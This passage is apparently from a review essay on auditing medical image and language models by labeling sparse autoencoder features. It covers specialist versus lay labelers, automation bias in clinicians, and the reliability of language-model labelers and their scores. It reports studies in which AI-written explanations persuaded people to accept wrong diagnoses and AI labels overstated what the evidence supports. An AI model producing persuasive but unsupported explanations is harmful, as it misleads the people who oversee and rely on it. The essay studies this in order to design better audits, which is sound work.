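With a checklist, a lay labeler could have approved some of the accepted signs too. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) recounts that programmers once built skin-cancer software to follow clinical checklists such as ABCD-E, which covers asymmetry, borders and colour. But a checklist is less useful for a sign that takes practice to recognise, such as an atypical pigment network, or for redness, which is easy to see but has several possible meanings.

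A model can use an accepted clinical sign in the wrong direction. ModelDerm, which was trained only on ordinary photographs, mistook a melanoma in one dermoscopic image for a benign growth partly because it was dark. An auditor who asked only whether pigmentation is relevant would have approved this. The auditor also has to check whether the cue pushes the prediction toward benign or malignant, and know which direction is correct.

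Scanoma made a more understandable mistake when it classified a benign growth as malignant because of its dark colour and atypical pigment network. The dermatologists on the team said they would have ordered a biopsy for the same reasons. A lay labeler who knew only that the answer was wrong might have blamed these two cues and removed them, although both are legitimate signs of melanoma.

### Who labels the features of medical models

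Radiology researchers have mostly left the labeling of SAE features to AI because there are too many for a doctor to review. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) examines MAIRA-2, which writes reports on chest X-rays. GPT-4o described its features, and a language model tested each description by using it to predict when the feature would be active. Only 288 of the 16,384 features (1.8%) had an F1 score above 0.75, while 46% scored below 0.5, the level expected from guessing.

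GPT-4o was given only the text that accompanied the X-rays, because the researchers doubted its ability to read the images. It could miss a feature that tracks something visible in the X-ray but not mentioned in the text. The scores also measure only whether a description predicts a feature's activity. A feature for the placement or removal of chest tubes had one of the best scores, 0.96, but an auditor would still have to judge whether that feature is relevant.

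In another example, GPT-4o described a feature as immediate notification of findings by telephone, and this description scored 0.86. When Bouzid and colleagues artificially strengthened the feature, MAIRA-2 added a small collapsed lung to one report but didn't mention a telephone call. They considered the change unrelated to the description. A radiologist might see a connection, because radiologists telephone other doctors about urgent findings, and a collapsed lung can be one of them. The feature may track urgency as well as the wording that goes with it, although a single report isn't enough to establish this.

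*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) also relied on AI labels, this time for features of CT and MRI scans. For each of two image models, a medical AI model called MedGemma described the 100 features that scored best on an automatic measure of clarity. A separate run of MedGemma then tried to pick the correct description of each feature from five options. It succeeded for 83 features of one model and 70 of the other, compared with about 20 expected from guessing. The descriptions covered things like scan type, body part and patient age. The scans came from a collection that excludes disease, so the test could not show whether MedGemma can describe signs of illness. Wesp and colleagues call expert evaluation a key next step.

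Pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, have been more involved. The developers of *Histoscope*, a tool for inspecting the features of a tissue-image model, tested it with two pathologists who did not know how the tool had labeled each feature. The pathologists agreed with the tool on all 50 features it had labeled as having a single meaning. It had labeled another 38 as mixing several meanings, but the pathologists saw a single meaning in 32 of these. Their knowledge corrected a systematic error in the labels, since the tool ranked features by how closely each one followed a single diagnosis, while the pathologists could recognise the same tissue structure in several diseases.

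The SAE has 49,152 features, according to its model card, *Histoscope UNI/SPIDER TopK SAE*, so the 88 that the pathologists saw in these two groups are only about 0.2% of the total. The pathologists also judged only whether each feature had one recognisable meaning, not whether a diagnostic model should use it.

In their prostate cancer study, Zafeiriou and colleagues could name features using only the structures that pathologists had marked consistently. The pathologists had looked for nine kinds of structure, but the researchers dropped three because the areas that at least two pathologists had marked were too small to model reliably.

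Vilars, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models*, argue that expert review is too hard to scale up, and replace most of it with a laboratory measurement. They compared groups of features with maps of gene activity in the same tissue, which show where particular types of cell are. A pathologist checked that these maps made sense but did not have to label the features. The method covers 52 cell types and leaves out some common ones, such as liver cells, because the gene data lacked their main markers. Like the other studies so far, it tests descriptions, so a model may do well by accurately representing a type of cell that has nothing to do with the diagnosis.

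### When pathologists judged relevance

PICASSO, a system for examining models of tissue images, comes closer to a full feature-level audit. In *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models* (Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues, 2026), two board-certified pathologists named SAE features from their activating examples. For subtler features, they also viewed a series of generated images in which the feature became steadily stronger. Both pathologists were on the research team, and the published procedure includes no blinding or measure of agreement, so it provides weaker evidence than *Histoscope* that other pathologists would choose the same names.

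The team then examined which features influenced particular diagnostic models. In a model that detects breast cancer in lymph nodes, the most influential feature was active on cords and sheets of large cells with enlarged nuclei, a sign that cancer has spread. Switching off the top five features changed over 80% of the model's "tumour" answers to "normal". A pathologist can approve the top feature with some confidence, because pathologists knew this sign long before the model was built.

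Tissue folds, which can form when a technician prepares a slide, were also easy to judge. To plant folds as a cue, Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues trained a classifier on data in which they appeared with normal tissue, then tested it on data in which they appeared with tumours. The classifier found only 61% of the tumours. Switching off five fold features raised that share to 95% without retraining. The researchers found those features using 2,000 images they had sorted by hand into folded and clean, then checked the candidates with generated images. A lay labeler could probably have reached the same verdict after learning what a fold is and how it forms.

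One model predicts whether a lung tumour has a mutation in the gene EGFR, which affects the choice of drugs. Two influential features in this model were active on "hobnailing", where tumour cells bulge into the opening of a gland. The pathologists recognised the pattern, but their field had not previously linked it to this mutation, so they could describe the features but could not say whether the model should use them.

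Across 530 patients, the two features had correlations of 0.19 and 0.33 with the mutation, which corresponds to about 4% and 11% of the variation. These patients came from the same collection as the model's training data. The correlations may reflect a real effect of the mutation or some other difference between the patients, and the researchers say the pattern needs testing on independent groups.

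A non-specialist can spot some failures. In *Pathway-Structured Privileged Distillation for Deployable Computational Pathology* (2026), a clinical expert reviewed the image evidence behind a breast cancer model's predictions. The review did not cover SAE features. For one wrong prediction, several of the areas the model weighted most heavily were background or nearly blank tissue.

### What a briefing can and cannot supply

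Part of a specialist's skill is knowing how much healthy people vary. A radiologist who has read thousands of normal chest X-rays has seen many unusual but harmless shadows, while a lay labeler with five activating examples has no such basis for comparison. Ford and Keane's participants also lacked this basis with Kannada digits.

Specialists also learn how to search an image. Radiologists, for example, check places where disease is easy to miss, such as the tops of the lungs and the area behind the heart. This skill and the sense of normal variation come from practice on many cases, and a page of instructions is unlikely to replace that practice. An audit tool can do some of the searching by highlighting an area or showing two versions side by side.

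A briefing can more easily explain why a cue appears, since one sentence is enough to explain the chest drain. But it is hard to know in advance which facts the labeler will need. DeGrave describes a skin-cancer system, approved for use in Europe, that relied partly on gentian violet, a dye surgeons use to mark skin. The dye is not a sign of melanoma, so someone writing a briefing on how to recognise the disease would have little reason to mention it.

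When skin grooves turned up in the skin-cancer audit, the team could connect them with age, sun exposure and the part of the body, and the dermatologists did not need a list of possible cues to do so. An overseer with little specialist time could therefore have lay labelers describe the cues that anyone can see, then ask the specialist what might have caused each one.

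## How explanations sway lay people and clinicians

A labeler often judges a feature after an AI has proposed a description of it, sometimes with a reason for keeping or removing it. Much of the evidence on how people handle such proposals comes from medical studies that measured how well people diagnose patients with an AI's advice. Participants in these studies judged patients rather than the model, but the results are still relevant to labeling where they show whether people notice that a stated reason is bad. A labeler needs the same ability if an AI recommends keeping a chest-drain feature because most patients with a collapsed lung have a drain.

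People often accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it, a tendency called automation bias. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, researchers first described this bias in aviation and later found it among doctors.

### Lay people judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested whether the type of explanation changes how readily people follow an AI. In their first experiment, 623 people without medical training read a short tutorial on the signs of melanoma, then each classified 12 photographs as showing either a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about 10 of the 12.

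One group saw only the AI's answer and how confident it was. The other groups also saw a heatmap, three similar photographs with the same label as the AI's answer, or a short written explanation. GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that can read images, wrote the explanations but did not make the diagnoses. The researchers gave it the classifier's answer, whether right or wrong, and asked for reasons visible in the photograph to support that answer.

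Participants were right 69.7% of the time before seeing any advice and 75.8% with advice. The table shows the change in percentage points for each type of explanation.

| Shown with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

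Written explanations had the best overall result only because the AI was usually right. If participants had just as readily followed an AI that was right less than about 61% of the time, its advice with written explanations would have made them perform worse.

Adding a written explanation to the AI's answer made the gain from right advice about 1.6 times as large and the loss from wrong advice about 1.4 times as large. The explanation made the AI more persuasive but did little to help people tell good advice from bad. The statistical evidence is modest, because neither the larger gain nor the larger loss was significant on its own, and a test of whether explanations widened the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice was only just significant (p = 0.035).

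Wrong advice lowered accuracy more than right advice raised it, but wrong reasons weren't necessarily more convincing, because participants who start at 69.7% can gain at most about 30 points and can lose nearly 70. If participants were equally accurate, before seeing advice, on the photographs given right advice and those given wrong advice, then right advice with a written explanation produced 44% of the possible gain, and wrong advice produced 30% of the possible loss. Lay people may therefore have resisted some of the wrong advice, though not enough to avoid a large drop in accuracy.

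They were worse at noticing poor explanations. Three dermatologists rated how accurately each explanation described the photograph and how well it supported a diagnosis. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, written explanations still raised accuracy by about 11 points more than heatmaps and 9 points more than similar photographs. The dermatologists agreed only moderately on these ratings (kappa 0.42 for accuracy and 0.37 for support), so the division into good and poor explanations is rough.

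The written explanations more often described an ambiguous sign as a clear one than described a sign that wasn't there, which was rare. For an unusual but harmless mole that the classifier had called melanoma, GPT-4V wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half." A lay person can confirm this by looking at the mole but doesn't know how lopsided a harmless mole can be, so a mostly accurate description leads them to a wrong conclusion. The same could happen with a feature if the AI describes it correctly but gives a bad reason for keeping it.

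### Did the physicians resist wrong advice?

Xu and colleagues gave a harder task to 153 primary care physicians, who typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin diseases. The AI was right about 79% of the time, and its advice raised the accuracy of the physicians' first diagnosis by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy changed by at most about two points, whichever explanation they saw. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article on the August 2026 journal version from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, describes the physicians' expertise as a firewall.

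This result is much weaker than it looks, because the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without the AI. Their accuracy could not have fallen by more than 11.5 points even if they had copied every wrong answer. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's different wrong one had been misled, but their accuracy stayed the same. A better measure would be how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

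The physicians also left a lot of good advice unused. Their first diagnosis was right only about a third of the time, even with advice from an AI that was right about four times in five. The correct diagnosis was among their three about 60% of the time, so many probably listed the AI's answer without putting it first. Ignoring all advice protects against wrong advice, but an overseer also needs to use good advice.

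The 320 medical students who did the same task are a fairer comparison for the physicians than the lay people are. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they got cases right only when the AI was right. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (95% interval 0.4 to 13.0). It was also 7.3 percentage points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease. Both differences suggest that expertise helps, but they are small.

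The measure also counts some people as deferential who just didn't know the answer. The AI was wrong on two or three cases per person. Someone with 11.5% accuracy who ignored the AI completely would get all of these cases wrong about three times in four. The physicians may therefore have looked less deferential partly because they knew more diagnoses, rather than because they were better at rejecting bad advice.

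A similar problem affects the claim that the people who most need help are the most easily misled. Before seeing advice, deferential lay participants were right 65.8% of the time and the others 72.5%. But Xu and colleagues classed participants as deferential only if they got both of the photographs wrong that the AI got wrong, and each of the twelve photographs accounts for 8.3 percentage points of accuracy. That definition could therefore produce most of the gap.

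Physicians gained least from written explanations (17.7 points, against 25.8 for the answer alone), though the difference was not significant. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports Xu's interpretation that clinicians check an explanation against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while lay people use it to form one. This is plausible for experts in general, but most of the diagnoses that physicians had in mind in this experiment were wrong.

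### Heatmaps on the wrong part of an X-ray

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to testing whether people notice a bad reason, because the researchers deliberately used models that made predictions for bad reasons. Hospital clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and used symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition.

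Each clinician judged two patients without AI, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a biased one. One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps. For the model that relied on age, the heatmaps marked bones instead of the lungs. Bone density indicates a patient's age.

Reports differ on how many people took part. *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, gives 572, while the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives 457. According to McKnight's Senior Living, the researchers randomly assigned 457 people, so that figure is better for judging the results. The larger number may include people who left before random assignment.

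Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows their accuracy with each model, in percent.

| Model | No heatmap | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | 75.9 | 77.4 |
| Biased | 61.7 | 63.9 |

The biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heatmaps recovered only 2.2 of these, which was not a significant improvement. The clinicians knew that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, not the spine, but didn't use that knowledge to reject the model's reason.

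One likely cause is a lack of interpretability expertise. Two thirds of the clinicians didn't know that an AI could be systematically biased for some groups of patients, so they may not have seen a strange heatmap as a warning. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A heatmap that highlights bone also doesn't show that the model is estimating age. A clinician who worked this out might even have approved of it, because pneumonia is more common in old people.

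The clinicians had to diagnose a patient, and no one asked them whether the model should be using bones. If an auditor had asked them that directly, most would probably have said no. The study therefore shows that clinicians may not judge a feature's relevance unless someone asks them to, rather than that they judge it badly.

Other studies have found small benefits from explanations, or none. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with an AI's answers and 82.7% when they also saw explanations; 34 of them improved and 20 got worse. A review of medical imaging research, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), describes a study in which an AI's answers raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy in reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps brought it to 88.5%,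 which was not a significant further gain. These averages combine results for right and wrong advice, so they don't show whether specialists could spot a bad reason.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch and colleagues ran a better test of whether experience protects people, which Sánchez describes in detail. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers made up a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

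| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy before the fall | With wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups started at about 80% accuracy, so theirs could drop much further than that of the physicians in the skin study. Wrong suggestions lowered the inexperienced radiologists' accuracy by 60 points and the very experienced ones' by 37. Experience clearly helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of these mammograms right. The radiologists made these mistakes in their own specialty, and the suggestions came without a persuasive explanation.

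The size of the drop probably doesn't apply to ordinary practice, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use and no patient depended on the ratings. Every mammogram also came with a suggestion, so the starting figures include any help from the right ones, and part of the drop may be the loss of that help rather than harm from the wrong suggestions. The figures for each level of experience are also imprecise, because the study had only 27 radiologists across three levels.

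An AI can also mislead experts by leaving something out. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. Similarly, in a feature-level audit, a specialist who sees that an AI labeler has flagged other features may examine an unflagged spurious feature less carefully than if there had been no flags at all.

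In another experiment in the review, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they were told it came from an AI or a human expert. Automation bias may therefore not depend mainly on the advice coming from a machine, and replacing an AI's proposed label with a colleague's may not solve the problem.

Training people about AI is not a complete solution either. Researchers gave advice from a language model to 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than the rest. No untrained physicians took part, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

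The studies suggest that expertise partly protects against wrong advice when the expert could have judged the case without help, but experts can still be misled and may not question the model's reasons. How much expertise helps may also depend on how hard the advice is to check. Sánchez suggests that AI works well in screening because a doctor can check a flagged area with little effort, whereas checking a complete diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. No one has tested this directly, but if it is right, an AI's proposed description of a feature should be safer than its proposed relevance judgement, because a labeler can check the description against a few images.

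### Judging before or after the AI

If an AI's answer influences how people see the evidence, having them judge the evidence first may help. Xu and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning participants to one of two orders. In the human-first order, participants answered without the AI's advice, then saw it and answered again. In the AI-first order, they answered with the advice shown alongside the photograph, then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden.

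The order made little difference to final accuracy. Human-first lay participants were 0.5 points more accurate (95% interval −1.7 to 2.6), and human-first physicians were 2.0 points less accurate (−9.1 to 5.0). The share of deferential participants was higher in the AI-first order, by an average of 8.4 points among lay people and by 19 points among physicians who saw written explanations, but these differences were not significant once the researchers accounted for other differences between participants.

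Xu and colleagues overstate their results when they call them "clear evidence" for asking the human first. The results are consistent with order affecting deference, but they don't establish that it does, and there is no sign in them that asking the human first improves accuracy overall. Feature labeling itself provides weak support, since one researcher using DECODE read the models' consensus first and later reversed three verdicts.

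### When labelers see a proposed label first

For an audit, the case for judging first depends partly on how accurate the labeler is. Suppose that a labeler is right with probability a and the AI with probability q. When they disagree, the labeler adopts the AI's verdict with probability d, whoever is right. The labeler's accuracy then changes by

d · (q − a)

Giving way to the AI helps a labeler when only the AI was right and hurts when only the labeler was right. The difference between the chances of these two events is q − a, where q is the AI's accuracy and a is the labeler's. If the AI is right 80% of the time and the labeler gives way in half of all disagreements, a lay labeler who is right 60% of the time gains 10 percentage points of accuracy, while a specialist who is right 90% of the time loses 5. An overseer who pays for a specialist's opinion should therefore be especially careful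 not to show them the AI's label first.

The danger is less obvious with lay labelers. Their accuracy may rise, but their judgments are then no longer independent of the AI's. An overseer who sees the labeler and the AI agree on 95% of features may take this as confirmation when the labeler has mostly copied the AI.

Recording the labeler's verdict before and after they see the AI's proposal reveals this influence. The labeler first examines the activating examples and writes a description and a relevance judgement, and only then sees what the AI proposed. If they change their answer from "don't know" to "irrelevant", the overseer knows that the verdict came from the AI. If they change a firm verdict, the overseer can ask which piece of evidence changed their mind and send the feature to someone who has not seen the AI's label. Similarly, the dermatologists who compared altered skin images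 didn't know which image the classifier had called malignant.

That the clinicians overlooked the heatmaps on bone suggests also asking labelers for the reason separately from the conclusion. Labelers who have to state why the cue appears in these images, and whether it would still appear if the patient were healthy, cannot simply approve a plausible paragraph. A lay labeler may not be able to answer, but admitting that is more useful to the overseer than repeating someone else's explanation.

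The overseer can also attach wrong AI labels, with convincing reasons, to some features whose correct verdict they already know, and count how often labelers abandon a correct verdict. These features should resemble the hard ones in the audit and appear throughout it. If the AI's first labels are all for obvious features, such as spelling mistakes, labelers may learn to trust it before they reach the features that require medical knowledge. The radiologists similarly saw ten right suggestions before the first wrong one.

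## Language models as labelers

A language model can also label features without a person reviewing its proposals, as in many studies of SAEs. The overseer then depends on the language model's knowledge of the subject, which may far exceed their own. The usual tests do not show whether that knowledge is enough, because they measure how well a language model describes features, not how well it judges their relevance.

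### Writing and scoring a description

Automated labeling usually takes two runs of a language model. One run writes a description of the feature, and the other uses the description to predict where the feature is active. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, print the prompts they used for this. For each feature, the procedure is as follows:

1. The first run reads 15 passages that activate the feature, with the active words marked and the strength of the activity beside them.
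2. It summarises what the feature responds to in one sentence of at most 30 words.
3. The second run sees the sentence but not the original passages. It reads 15 new passages and lists those in which the feature should be active.
4. The score is the share of these predictions that are right.

In their example, the marked words include "round", "circular" and "cylindrical", and the description is about words for round shapes. One of the new passages mentions the eleventh round of a sports season. The second run must predict whether the feature is also active on this meaning of "round", and a wrong prediction lowers the score. The score can therefore reveal a description that is too broad or too narrow.

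None of the four steps involves the audited model's task, which is why the chest-tube feature in the X-ray model MAIRA-2 could score so well whether or not a model should use it. The score also doesn't measure the feature's effect on the output. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* points out that even an accurate description of this kind can't specify what changes when someone ablates the feature.

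A high score may not mean that the description is precise. Suppose a feature is active on the names of three herpes drugs but is described only as "names of medicines". If the test passages where the feature is inactive are random web text, few of them mention any medicine, so the vague description predicts almost as well as the exact one. A harder test would include passages about other drugs.

Wesp and colleagues tested descriptions that the medical model MedGemma wrote for features two image models found in CT and MRI scans. MedGemma picked the right description from five options for 83 of 100 features of one image model and 70 of 100 of the other. But the four wrong options were descriptions of other features chosen at random, so the right one often only had to name the correct body part or type of scan. MedGemma also saw the same five images when it wrote a description and when it picked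 one, so the test couldn't show whether the description fit other images, and a misreading that MedGemma made both times would have passed.

There is better evidence that descriptions written by a language model can work for medical text. In *Explanations that Transfer*, medical experts used such descriptions to predict whether a feature would be active in a passage. Their only mistakes were missing 3 of the 15 active passages, which suggests that some descriptions were too narrow.

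### How much the scores depend on chance

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether a feature keeps its score when researchers change details of the procedure that should not matter. They scored about 250 features in each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. One of their scores, "detection", is close to the procedure above. Another, "simulation", asks the language model to predict how active the feature is on every token.

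The table gives the intraclass correlation for each change, first for Pythia-160M and then for Apertus-8B. A value near 1 means the differences between features stayed the same.

| What changed | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of activating examples | 0.18, 0.07 | −0.02, −0.05 |
| Collection of texts | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.03, 0.16 |
| Language model that writes the description | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.57, 0.44 |
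| Wording of the description | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.86, 0.93 |

Rewording a description made little difference, but choosing a new random set of examples changed the scores almost completely. On Pythia-160M, this choice alone accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, while the type of SAE accounted for less than 7%. Changing the collection of texts may legitimately affect scores to some extent, since a feature for computer code would rarely activate on Wikipedia, but that can't explain why scores also change when different examples are drawn from the same collection.

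On Pythia-160M, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text, even though individual features moved up and down the ranking. The ten best-scoring features from one random draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as chance would predict. An overseer who trusts only the highest-scoring features may therefore be relying on a list that would change with another draw.

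Repeating the procedure and averaging the scores would help, but it takes many repeats. If the random errors are independent and one draw has an intraclass correlation of ρ, the average of k draws has

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Detection would need about 14 draws on Pythia-160M and 40 on Apertus-8B to reach 0.75, which van der Ben and colleagues count as good. The study measured only how consistent the scores are, so reaching 0.75 would not show that they capture what a feature means.

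### Agreement with lay annotators

Researchers often defend an automated labeler by showing that it agrees with people. In the study by Jin and colleagues, three lay annotators' predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the resulting feature scores averaged only 0.74, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86.

The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. About 12 of each annotator's 450 predictions were mismatches. Each feature has only 15 test passages, so a single mismatch can change its score by almost 7 percentage points. Most SAEs in the study averaged about 92%, or roughly one wrong prediction per feature. With scores this close together, a dozen mismatches can reorder many of the features. GPT-5-mini is a good substitute for these annotators on a typical passage, but less reliable for deciding which features have the best descriptions.

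Neither figure is evidence of expert-level labeling. The features came from a general language model that the researchers ran on ordinary web text. If a feature tracked a distinction that only a pharmacologist would notice, an annotator and a language model could both miss it and still agree perfectly. If only the language model noticed it, its correct label would lower the agreement score. To test for expert-level labeling, researchers need to find features whose meaning experts recognise and lay people do not, and check whether the language model's labels match the experts'.

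### Asking a language model about relevance

In the automated version of SHIFT, Karvonen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how closely each feature was related to concepts such as "gender", "professor" and "nurse". They prompted it to summarise the feature's strongest contexts in one sentence and the words the feature promotes in another, and to explain its decision briefly before giving the ratings. A score of 4 means most of the evidence is clearly related to the concept, and 0 means none of it is even distantly related. The method then ablates the influential features that Claude considers unrelated to the profession.

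With this prompt, the language model judges whether a feature is related to a concept, which is much easier than judging whether a classifier should use it. In one of the prompt's worked examples, a feature for radio and television stations gets a 4 for "filmmaker". By the same standard, a chest drain is related to a collapsed lung, so the language model would probably give it a 4 and the method would keep it. The approach works for professors and nurses because the researchers had already decided that gender was irrelevant, and the language model only had to sort features by topic.

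Under the prompt, the language model must also treat a feature as unrelated to every concept if it can't find a coherent description. If unrelated features are then ablated, the classifier loses every feature the labeler fails to understand, which could include legitimate evidence when the labeler knows the subject poorly. Karvonen and colleagues noticed that the language model often gave related features a score of 0, so they counted any score of 1 or more as a relation. After they adjusted the prompt using 60 examples they had labeled by hand, the language model's kappa with their labels was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. Agreement could be lower on new features, because they tuned the prompt on their own examples.

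SAE scores before and after the language model's filter correlate at 0.81, which is a good reason to leave it out when comparing SAEs. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests for SAEs, leaves out the language model to avoid its cost and possible bias.

The correlation doesn't show that the language model's judgements were right. Both scores start from the same ranked features and use the same classifiers and test data, so they would probably correlate somewhat even if the filter discarded features at random. Most of the features chosen using hidden labels also passed the filter, so the two versions ablate much the same features. A fairer test of the judgements would compare the language model's filter with a random one that discards the same number of features.

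*UNMASK* (2026) addresses relevance more directly, although it looks for patterns in a text classifier's training data rather than for internal features. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes recurring patterns that are "not logically necessary" for the task. For each pattern, it also writes a rule that a computer can apply to any text, and later steps test whether the pattern affects the classifier. The rule is useful to a non-expert because it defines the pattern exactly. But logical necessity is a poor standard in medicine, where hardly any sign is necessary for a diagnosis. A labeler that applied it literally would reject good evidence along with spurious cues, and telling these apart takes domain expertise.

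### Students and a language model remove concepts

Enouen and Galhotra had six computer science students pick out the spurious concepts from a set expressed in words, such as "beach". They also had GPT-3.5-turbo, an old and weak model by current standards, judge these concepts. The model followed a more specific rule than the students did. Under its rule, a concept is spurious if it is not a physical attribute of the object and may match the label only because of bias in the data.

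The table shows the classifier's accuracy, in percent, on the group of images where it did worst. "Retrained" means the researchers used the judge's choices in the retraining method they had designed for such feedback.

| Who chose the concepts | Birds, removed only | Birds, retrained | Cats and dogs, removed only | Cats and dogs, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 13.9 | 51.9 | 73.9 | 89.3 |
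| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.5 | 58.3 | 79.6 | 87.5 |

Before any change, the classifiers scored 25.8% on the birds and 84.5% on the pets. After retraining, the classifiers based on the students' choices and those based on GPT-3.5-turbo's scored about equally well. The difference on the birds was small compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was 16.2 points for the students and 6.0 for GPT-3.5-turbo.

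These figures are a weak measure of the verdicts because retraining can repair the damage from some wrong ones. The language model removed more concepts than the students did, and on the birds its choices left the classifier almost useless on the worst group before retraining. The figures also don't compare AI with experts. The paper presents the method as a tool for domain experts, but none of the judgements needed an ornithologist, because any adult can tell that a beach is background.

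Enouen and Galhotra also let GPT-3.5-turbo choose concepts for a classifier of skin growths, whose known spurious cues included rulers, ink and hair. The classifier's AUC rose from 0.39, worse than guessing, to 0.58, only slightly better than guessing. No dermatologist judged the same concepts, so we can't tell how much of the remaining poor performance came from the language model's choices.

### Comparisons with experts

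Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, looked for features that control personality traits such as extraversion. They strengthened or weakened each of 723 candidate features while a model answered open-ended questions, and a language model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, judged whether the answers changed as expected. Three psychologists judged the same features. Qwen accepted 286, the psychologists accepted 138, and both accepted 103.

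The language model therefore found 75% of the features that the psychologists accepted, but the psychologists rejected 64% of those it accepted. Overall agreement was 70%, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.31. The psychologists may sometimes have been wrong, and the task was to judge a feature's effect, not its relevance. But if their verdicts are the standard, the language model identified personality traits in the answers far too often.

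Clinicians rated the labels more favorably in a study of models that predict outcomes for intensive care patients, such as death in hospital. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduces an SAE whose features each cover a few measurements over a stretch of time. A language model named the features from the patients' recorded values, and four clinicians rated 30 of the names, with averages of 4.07 to 4.40 out of 5. Agreement among the clinicians was fairly weak, with a kappa between 0.11 and 0.47, although this is partly to be expected when most ratings are high.

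These labels typically went wrong by naming a specific cause that the evidence couldn't support. For example, falling blood pressure and a fast pulse might prompt the label "septic shock", even though severe bleeding can produce the same pattern. A lay overseer would find that label more convincing than "low blood pressure with a fast pulse", and wouldn't be able to tell that the evidence didn't support it.

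### AI and physicians by years of experience

There is more evidence on diagnosis than on feature labeling. *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (Anriot, Yan and colleagues, *JAMA Dermatology*, 2026) compared 652 physicians with three AI systems, which were specialised image models, not language models. The 1,117 cases deliberately included rare and unusual growths, and in each test a physician sorted 100 cases into nine diagnostic categories. PanDerm, the best of the AI systems, had one version that used only images and another that also used patient information.

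| Reader | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Physicians with under 1 year of experience | 59.1% |
| Physicians with under 3 years | 68.2% |
| Physicians with over 10 years | 74.2% |
| Older image network | 56.7% |
| PanDerm, images only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm with patient information | 66.3% |

The figure for "under 3 years" must leave out the least experienced physicians. The average for all physicians was 65.9%, which would be impossible if the whole under-3-years group scored 68.2% and everyone else did better.

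PanDerm did about as well as physicians with three to ten years of experience and only two points worse than the most experienced ones. The image-only version did better than the physicians on the simpler question of whether a growth was benign or malignant. Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) gives its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, as 0.82, against 0.65 for physicians overall. The physicians raised more false alarms, but the most experienced of them missed the fewest cancers.

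The most worrying result for an audit is that PanDerm got worse when it had more context. *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) quotes the researchers' explanation that the clinical photographs in the test were more distant and complex than those in PanDerm's training. This is a fault of one system, and a language model might handle the same information well. But judging relevance depends heavily on context, so an AI's skill at reading images is not a good guide to how well it judges relevance. The patients were also mostly of European origin, and few had darker skin, so the ranking could change in other populations.

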